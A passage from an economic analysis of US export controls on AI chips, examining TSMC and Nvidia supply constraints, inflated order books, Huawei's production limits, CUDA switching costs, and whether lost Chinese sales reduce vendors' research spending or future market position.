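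TSMC has more to lose than Nvidia from building too much, since it would own the empty factories. It told investors on 15 October that it saw no sign of weaker demand. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reports that TSMC makes its own estimate of demand, which accounts for cloud companies' finances, data-centre construction and electricity supply. TSMC had sent a team to the United States to check on power and construction. It found that demand exceeded supply and expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

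TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, was less definite about where the gap was heading. According to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, he said on the same call that it was still large, but that he couldn't judge whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC kept expanding. TSMC also had a reason to sound confident that day, because Asian chip shares were falling on worries that AI companies would run short of money or slow down.

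TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, from earlier in 2026, quotes TSMC as saying that a new factory takes two to three years to build, and forecasts that supply will stay tight for the next three years. The table shows when TSMC expects its new 3-nanometre plants, which can make processors for Rubin and Google's newest TPU, to start volume production.

| Plant | Expected start |
|---|---|
| New plant in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
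| Second plant in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027, brought forward slightly |
| Second plant in Japan | 2028 |
| Another new plant in Tainan | First half of 2028 |

TSMC can also convert older production lines in the meantime. The dates for the Arizona plant and the second Tainan plant come from 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026). Its account of the October call gives an average analyst forecast of $75 billion for TSMC's capital spending in 2027, with UBS forecasting as much as $90 billion. TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026, well above the $53.6 billion that analysts had expected before it raised its plan in July, according to S&P Global (2026). Money spent on a new building in 2027 would mostly produce chips in 2029 or later, so today's spending is a better guide to slack at the end of the decade than to slack next year.

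The packaging shortage may ease sooner. In July, TSMC said its packaging capacity was still short, and it planned to spend 10–20% of its 2026 budget on packaging, testing and the masks used to print chips (Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026)). TSMC also said that rivals entering packaging would help it sell more wafers, so it may accept losing some of that work. It is harder to predict when the memory shortage will end. IFP expected no mass production from new SK Hynix and Micron plants before 2027, and extra wafers or packaging can't end the chip shortage without more memory.

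Capacity for accelerators could also come from other products. In the third quarter of 2026, 21% of TSMC's revenue came from smartphones and 68% from high-performance computing, which includes accelerators. If phone sales fell, TSMC could make accelerators on some of the wafers it now uses for phone chips, without building anything.

Supply could also catch up if demand weakened. In August, Kress said the growth of the leading AI laboratories was "limited by compute" rather than by customers (Fortune, 2026). But the laboratories and the cloud companies that serve them need outside funding to pay for that compute. Fortune put Nvidia's maximum exposure on its guarantees at $108.5 billion at that point, most of it for a campus in Ohio that will house Nvidia systems leased to OpenAI. Nvidia was also working with investment firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. If lenders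 became more cautious, open buyers could stop ordering much faster than TSMC could stop building.

### A rough calculation for Nvidia

The lost-sales formula gives an idea of how far demand would have to fall before the controls reduced Nvidia's sales of new chips. In August, customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's revenue would double to about $847 billion in its next financial year, but Nvidia expects enough supply for about $741 billion. The table assumes that Chinese firms would buy $54 billion of chips if both governments allowed it, which is the value of the 2 million H200s they had reportedly ordered by January 2026.

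| Open demand compared with customers' forecasts | Open demand | Sales lost to the controls |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | $847bn | 0 |
| 10% lower | $763bn | 0 |
| 15% lower | $720bn | $21bn |
| 20% lower | $678bn | $54bn |

Nvidia loses nothing until open demand falls about one-eighth short of the forecasts. Its losses then grow quickly, and when demand is 20% short it loses the whole Chinese market.

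This calculation is crude because it treats all of Nvidia's revenue as coming from one interchangeable product and uses August forecasts that customers may since have raised. Whatever reduced open demand might reduce Chinese demand too, and Beijing might keep the chips out anyway. Nvidia could also supply more than it forecast, which would bring the turning point closer unless demand grew as well. In August, it expected revenue of $108 billion for the quarter to October, but its actual revenue was $115.8 billion.

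### Why order books overstate demand

In a shortage, customers outside China have the same reason to exaggerate their needs as the Chinese firms that ordered the RTX Pro 5500. Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, analysed a supplier with limited capacity whose customers know their own needs better than it does. They showed that under many common ways of sharing out scarce goods, customers inflate their orders to get a larger share.

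Suppose the vendor in the invented example again has only 100,000 chips, a ban is in force, and the vendor divides the chips among open buyers in proportion to their orders. Open buyers need 130,000. A cloud company that needs 1,300 chips and orders 1,300 gets 1,000. If it orders about 1,700 while the other buyers order only what they need, it gets all 1,300. But the others can inflate their orders too. If every buyer orders double what it needs, the cloud company gets 1,000 chips again, and total orders rise to 260,000.

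The vendor now appears to need 160% more capacity, when 30% more would meet real demand. If it treats the orders as genuine and doubles its capacity to 200,000, it will have 70,000 chips that no open buyer wants, and it will lose all 25,000 restricted sales to the ban. Once buyers see that everyone will get enough chips, they cancel their extra orders, and the order book suddenly shrinks from 260,000 to 130,000 even though nobody needs fewer chips.

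Over-ordering can also help end the shortage. Cachon and Lariviere found that a supplier may build more capacity under an allocation rule that customers can manipulate than under one that makes them order honestly.

Nvidia gives priority to customers that have sites and money ready, which should limit over-ordering, since a buyer gains little from asking for more chips than it can install. But a customer can still order early, or order from Nvidia, AMD and Google at once and cancel whichever order would arrive last. Further up the supply chain, TSMC guards against the same problem by checking on construction and electricity supply.

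The calculation for Nvidia depends a good deal on whether customers' forecasts were inflated. If their August forecasts were 14% above their actual needs, supply would already have caught up with demand.

### Factories that nobody builds

The lost-sales formula treats capacity as given, but a ban can affect how much capacity firms build. Suppose the vendor in the invented example plans its capacity several years ahead and wants just enough to serve everyone it can sell to. It plans to make 155,000 chips a year without a ban, or 130,000 if it expects a permanent ban. Its factories are full either way, so the formula gives no lost sales, even though the vendor sells 25,000 fewer chips a year under the ban.

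A vendor could therefore be sold out every year and still lose all of its restricted sales. The loss would be somewhat smaller than with idle factories, since the vendor or its suppliers would avoid paying for capacity they didn't need. The open buyers would gain nothing from the ban, because there would be no chips to redirect to them.

This is probably not happening on a large scale yet. TSMC is building nearly 20 plants at once and says chipmaking equipment is also in short supply. A supplier already expanding as fast as it can would not build more for Chinese customers. Wei has also said TSMC doesn't want to leave business to others, and it is discussing whether to use capacity at TeraFab, a chip factory project started by Tesla and SpaceX.

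The effect will matter more once suppliers can choose how fast to grow. Nvidia already leaves Chinese data-centre accelerators out of its forecasts. If it books capacity for 2028 and later on the same basis, its suppliers will be planning for a market without China. A vendor that expected the controls to loosen would book more, but would risk having no buyers for the extra chips if the controls stayed in place.

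### Signs to watch

The signs that matter most concern buyers outside China, and few of them appear in Nvidia's total revenue.

- *Delivery times.* New orders for B300s took 26–40 weeks in November 2026. If waiting times fall while TSMC is not yet making many more chips, buyers are probably cancelling.
- *Payment terms.* In late 2025, customers took an average of 53 days to pay Nvidia, according to Boardroom Alpha. A large rise would suggest that Nvidia was offering easier credit to keep up its sales. Nvidia has already given some customers longer to pay, so this figure may rise a little without any slack.
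- *Rents for the newest chips.* Falling rents for old chips could simply mean that better ones have arrived. Falling rents for Rubin systems would be a stronger sign that cloud companies have enough.
- *Nvidia's commitments and stock.* Stock was about 1.3 times quarterly cost of sales in mid-2026. If that ratio rises while Nvidia stops adding to its supply commitments, it has probably ordered more than open buyers want.
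- *TSMC's spending plans.* In October, TSMC said it was too early to give a figure for 2027. It cut its 2022 plan from at least $40 billion to about $36 billion within nine months, when the last chip shortage ended.

Spare supply would probably appear in one product or region first. Some cloud companies in Asia already have spare B300 capacity because of the November 2026 rule, while buyers elsewhere are waiting months for the same chip. If those companies fill their machines with American and European customers within a few months, unrestricted buyers are still queuing, but if they have to keep cutting their rents, the queue is shorter than it looks from Nvidia's order book.

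## Do sales lost today cost the vendor later?

A vendor that sells every refused chip to somebody else keeps its revenue this year, but it may lose the refused customers for good. In May 2025, when Nvidia reported the H20 sales it had missed, Huang seemed much less concerned about that money than about American suppliers' future position, according to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia revenue soars, but Huang laments China export controls*. The argument runs like this:

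1. Chinese firms that can't buy Nvidia's chips buy Chinese ones, and their money pays for better Chinese chips.
2. Programmers rewrite their software for the Chinese chips, so they have less reason to go back to Nvidia.
3. Larger production runs make each Chinese chip cheaper.
4. Chinese chipmakers then compete with Nvidia at home and abroad.

Huang emphasized developers, saying that half of the world's AI researchers were in China and that "the platform that wins China is positioned to lead globally". He valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year and said that keeping American firms out of it only strengthened Chinese chipmakers. The Decoder reports that he also wanted Chinese AI models such as DeepSeek's to run best on American hardware, because their use would help improve that hardware.

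The $50 billion looks high for Nvidia alone. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a projection of $67 billion for China's whole AI chip market in 2030. Nvidia would need three-quarters of that market to reach $50 billion. But the projection may be based on the controls staying in place.

### How much Chinese chipmakers sell

凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) reports the best count, from the market research firm IDC, for the first half of 2026. The smaller makers' shipments in the table are calculated from their market shares.

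| Maker | Share of accelerators shipped in China | Shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (owned by Alibaba) | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (owned by Baidu) | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |

Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 chips, or 44%, from a year earlier. Huawei's rose by about half that number, from a little over 300,000. Nine of the 11 Chinese makers that IDC tracks also grew. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, so money is moving to Chinese chipmakers.

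Other accounts differ from IDC's. Eric Xu, a Huawei executive, said that Huawei's Ascend accelerators already outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Huang said Nvidia had "dropped to zero" there, though he was presumably talking about advanced data-centre chips. IDC didn't say which Nvidia products it counted. Nvidia's licensed H200 sales in the quarter to July came to fewer than about 33,000 chips, so most of the 678,000 that IDC counted must be something else, perhaps weaker permitted cards or chips bought unofficially.

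Forecasts for the Chinese makers have tended to exceed their sales. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expected them to take nearly all of the Chinese market, but Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put their share at just over half in July. Tom's Hardware reported that Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, and the company shipped about a fifth of that in the first six months.

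### Huawei is short of capacity too

Huawei's share of chip shipments overstates its share of computing power because its chips are weaker. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, reached a similar figure even after assuming that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which it called very aggressive. It put Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If Huawei only repeats its first-half shipments in the second half of 2026, it will sell about 1.1 million chips that year, which on CFR's figures would be a little over 2% of Nvidia's computing power.

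Limited chip manufacturing has helped hold Huawei back. Its chips come largely from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend AI chip, compared with about three at TSMC. In 2024 and 2025, Huawei relied partly on a stockpile of TSMC-made processor dies that it had acquired despite the controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the stockpile at 2.9 million dies, according to The Decoder.

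High-bandwidth memory (HBM) now limits Huawei's output more than die production does. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have enough capacity for millions of Ascend dies a month by the end of 2025, but the dies are no use without memory. Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Huawei, like Nvidia, therefore has more customers than it can supply. A buyer that Washington or Beijing blocks from buying Nvidia chips can't make Huawei produce more this year. It can only join Huawei's queue or bid up the price. Dividing Huawei's revenue by its estimated shipments gives about $9,300 per chip in 2025 and, if the second half of 2026 matches the first, about $10,500 in 2026. These figures mix several sources, and the newer chip is better, but they show no sign yet that Huawei's chips are getting cheaper to buy as it makes more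 of them.

The extra money could still matter in a few years, because Huawei is building its own factories and working with the Chinese memory maker CXMT on HBM. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow by 2030, and the weaker performance of each chip to become the main limit after that. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026) gives a scenario in which Chinese makers ship 9–10 million accelerators a year by 2030. They shipped roughly a million in the first half of 2026, so shipments would have to grow by almost 50% a year.

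The American ban on selling the best accelerators gives Huawei more customers, but American limits on chipmaking equipment and memory reduce the number it can serve. Nvidia's long-run argument concerns the first effect, and it would be much stronger without the equipment and memory limits.

### Leaving Nvidia's software

CUDA, Nvidia's platform for writing programs that run on its chips, is a large part of why its customers stay. Suppose a firm buys $100 million of Nvidia chips a year, and rewriting its software for Huawei's would cost $60 million. Spread over three years, that is $20 million a year, so Huawei would have to be about 20% cheaper to win the firm over. If a ban forces the firm to switch, it pays the $60 million anyway. When the ban ends, Nvidia no longer has that 20% advantage, and it may have to persuade the firm to pay to move back.

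So far, Chinese firms seem to have moved only part of their work to Chinese chips. Epoch AI describes the software for those chips as unstable and badly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep training models on Western chips for at least the next few years when they can get them. Li also found that Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models. After four years of controls, Chinese customers were still showing interest in more than 6 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weakened Nvidia card, although Castellano notes that the figure doesn't represent booked orders.

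Chinese companies' renting of chips abroad has probably helped Nvidia keep developers, since a Chinese engineer using a Blackwell in Malaysia still writes for CUDA. The November 2026 rule on remote access may therefore do more to move developers to Huawei than earlier limits on chip sales did.

### Competing outside China

Chinese industries have expanded abroad from a large home market before. *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (Varas and Varadarajan, 2020), a Boston Consulting Group study, looked at solar panels, telecoms equipment, smartphones, flat-panel displays and LEDs. As Chinese firms grew in these industries, the operating margins of the leading foreign firms fell by 51% to 91%.

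The telecoms case is less clear than it looks because a slump in demand caused much of the decline and no export control was involved. The three North American leaders, Lucent, Nortel and Motorola, lost 45% of their combined revenue between 2000 and 2005, after the dot-com crash, and cut research from $12 billion to $6.7 billion. Chinese firms were introducing cheaper equipment at around the same time. Varas and Varadarajan also point out that China caught up in solar panels, displays and smartphones within five to seven years because it had access to foreign technology. South Korea and Taiwan needed 15–20 years to lead in memory and chip manufacturing.

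Huawei probably has few accelerators to spare for export while its customers in China are short of them. Its most likely opening is in the Southeast Asian countries to which Nvidia stopped sending servers in November. Buyers elsewhere may worry that they will be cut off next. *Collateral Damage*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, suggests that firms in third countries may prefer suppliers less likely to impose future restrictions on them.

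While Nvidia is sold out, a Huawei sale in Thailand costs it nothing, because it has another customer for the chip. It loses revenue only once supply catches up with demand. In the meantime, each chip sold to China would be one that a buyer in an unrestricted market doesn't get, and some of those buyers may switch to Google or AMD and rewrite their software. The argument that losing Chinese sales hurts Nvidia in the long run therefore depends on Chinese customers being harder to win back than others. That is plausible, since Chinese firms face pressure from their government to stay with local suppliers.

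### What Beijing would do anyway

China wanted its own chip industry long before the accelerator controls. Its "Made in China 2025" plan set a target of 70% self-sufficiency in chips, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2025), a Washington think tank, says China still aims for at least that much by the end of the decade. Varas and Varadarajan estimated that the plan alone would reduce American chipmakers' 48% share of the world market by 2–5 percentage points. They put the loss at 8 points if the American restrictions of early 2020 continued and 18 points under a complete ban. By these estimates, American restrictions do most of the harm, though Beijing's policy also matters.

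More recent evidence suggests that Beijing played a larger part in Nvidia's decline in China. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes the decline both to American limits and to Beijing's policies of promoting local chips and requiring firms to seek approval to import Nvidia's. In the first half of 2026, Washington was prepared to license H200s and Nvidia had them in stock, but Beijing kept most of them out, and Huawei sold 572,000 chips. It is hard to blame Washington alone for Huawei's growth, at least in those months.

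Access to the Chinese market doesn't prevent strong rivals from emerging there either. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* gives the example of Tesla, whose Chinese competitors now use suppliers it built up and workers it trained in China. Before 2018, American chip firms could sell a wide range of products in China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that these sales earned them revenue but also helped China develop competitive capabilities.

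CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* credits the controls with prompting an all-out, state-backed drive for self-sufficiency in every part of chipmaking. The controls also gave private firms their own reason to take part. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* lists three motives for buying Chinese chips, mainly older types: insurance against future controls, government pressure and better local products. The controls are likely to have the largest effect on private firms such as ByteDance and Tencent, which are freer to choose their suppliers than state-funded data centres and would probably buy far more from Nvidia if they could count on its deliveries.

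### Does lost revenue mean less research?

Chip companies also argue that sales in China pay for the research that keeps them ahead. The two best-known models of this effect are ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) and a Boston Consulting Group study commissioned by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's trade body. Both cover every kind of chip, from memory to sensors.

| Model and scenario | Lost revenue per year | Cut in research per year |
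|---|---|---|
| Varas and Varadarajan: restrictions of early 2020 continue | $36bn (16%) | $5–10bn (13–25%) |
| Varas and Varadarajan: complete ban | $83bn (37%) | At least $12bn (30%), and up to 60% |
| ITIF: American firms lose a quarter of Chinese sales | $19bn (6%) | About $3bn (6%) |
| ITIF: American firms lose all Chinese sales | $77bn (24%) | About $14bn (24%) |

ITIF assumes that American firms lose the $77 billion in chip sales they made in China in 2024 and replace none of them. It divides the lost sales among other countries' firms in proportion to their existing market shares, then multiplies them by 17.7%, the share of revenue that the American industry spent on research that year. Mainland Chinese firms get only $9 billion, less than half of what South Korean firms get. Even after ten years, a complete break raises Chinese firms' share of the world market by only about one percentage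 point. The model therefore gives little support to the fear that refused sales will build up Chinese rivals.

Varas and Varadarajan also assume that refused sales go to other suppliers and that American firms don't replace them, apart from a gain of about $4 billion as Chinese device makers lose ground abroad. In their estimate, American firms lose $62 billion because Chinese customers are forced to switch suppliers, and another $25 billion because the resulting cuts in research leave American products behind elsewhere. They think firms would need to cut research by up to 60% to keep shareholders' returns acceptable.

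These assumptions are reasonable for an analog chip or a sensor made in factories with spare capacity, but not for accelerators in a shortage. If Nvidia can redirect 90% of a refused order to other buyers, ITIF's method should apply only to the remaining 10%, and the estimated cut in research falls by 90%.

The forecasts have not been accurate so far. Varas and Varadarajan expected American firms to lose 8 points of market share within three to five years if the restrictions stayed, and Washington then tightened them. By ITIF's figures, American firms had 50.4% of the world market in 2024, slightly more than in 2018. Chinese firms had 4.5%, below the roughly 7% that Varas and Varadarajan forecast. The AI boom, which the model did not include, probably explains much of the difference. Both studies also have backers with an interest in the result. According to the biographical note in *The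 China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026), by ITIF's president, Castro, the foundation's supporters include corporations.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared research spending at 30 chip companies. Those that said on investor calls that the October 2022 controls had affected them spent 68% more on research in the two years after the controls than in the two years before. Companies that reported no effect raised their spending by 27%. The study acknowledges that the affected firms were also the ones selling into the AI boom, so it can't rule out that they would have spent even more without the controls. It does show that they still had enough money to increase their research spending.

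Nvidia's accounts are stronger evidence for the same point. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, about 43% of its net income. Its operating expenses, which cover research, sales and administration, were $9.2 billion. At the end of the quarter, its board had authorised another $227.3 billion of buybacks, enough for about two more years at the same pace.

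Nvidia's spending also follows its revenue less closely than it does in the models. Over the year to October 2026, its quarterly revenue rose by $58.8 billion and its quarterly operating expenses by $3.4 billion, or less than six cents for each extra dollar of revenue. At that ratio, gaining or losing $50 billion a year in sales to China, with no offsetting change in other sales, would change total operating expenses by about $3 billion a year. ITIF's ratio gives almost $9 billion for research alone, which is still less than a third of what Nvidia paid out to shareholders in one quarter.

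Nvidia's payouts to shareholders show that it isn't short of cash for research, but a bigger market could still lead it to do more. Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company sells one million or two million, so Nvidia might take on projects it would otherwise skip if it could sell to China. The buyback authority also only permits spending, and Nvidia could stop using it if sales fell. Its payouts aren't evidence about AMD or the makers of chipmaking equipment, which have less money to spare.

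### How large would the later loss have to be?

Nvidia resumed making H200s for China in March 2026, during a shortage, possibly to keep its Chinese customers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a vendor gives up now and how much it saves later.

Money that arrives later is worth less today. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $110 next year has a present value of $100. Suppose the vendor can earn G more this year by selling scarce chips to open buyers, and that neglecting its Chinese customers then costs it L a year from year n onwards, for ever. The two are equal when

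L = G × r × (1 + r)^(n − 1)

where r is the discount rate. The table gives the break-even loss for each $1 billion gained now, at 10%.

| First year of the loss | Annual loss, if it never ends | Annual loss, if it lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100m | $163m |
| 5 | $146m | $238m |
| 10 | $236m | $384m |
| 15 | $380m | $618m |

At a discount rate of 15%, which may suit a riskier business better, a permanent loss with a present value of $1 billion would have to be about $262 million a year if it started in year 5, or $528 million a year if it started in year 10.

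If a B200 sells for $36,000, the vendor earns the same per unit of memory from a B200 as from an H200, so the only cost of selling an H200 to a Chinese buyer is the 25% tariff of up to $6,750. On a million H200s, the most Washington might have licensed, the vendor would give up as much as $6.75 billion. To be worth that, the sales would have to protect roughly $1 billion a year of gross profit from year 5, or $1.6 billion from year 10. Year 5 is a reasonable guess for when this gain would start, since Huawei should have more memory by about 2030 and Nvidia's shortage may have ended by then.

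One billion dollars is less than 3% of the gross profit Nvidia would make on $50 billion of Chinese sales at its usual margin. If selling a million H200s now raised Nvidia's chance of holding that whole market by three percentage points, the expected gain in profit would cover the $1 billion.

Nvidia's argument that sales today protect sales later assumes that there will be a market to hold. If Washington still bars Nvidia's best chips in 2031, today's sales can't protect future sales of those chips in China, and any return has to come from selling weaker chips and keeping Huawei out of other countries. If Beijing still wants Chinese companies to use local chips, selling them a million H200s probably won't change that. Nvidia's large H20 sales before April 2025 didn't stop Beijing from discouraging purchases of the same chip later that year.

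Chinese firms would also have to trust that the supply will last. They have already seen Washington stop sales of three chips that Nvidia designed for them. A firm that expects Washington to withdraw the next licence will buy the H200s and keep paying its engineers to adapt its software to Ascend.
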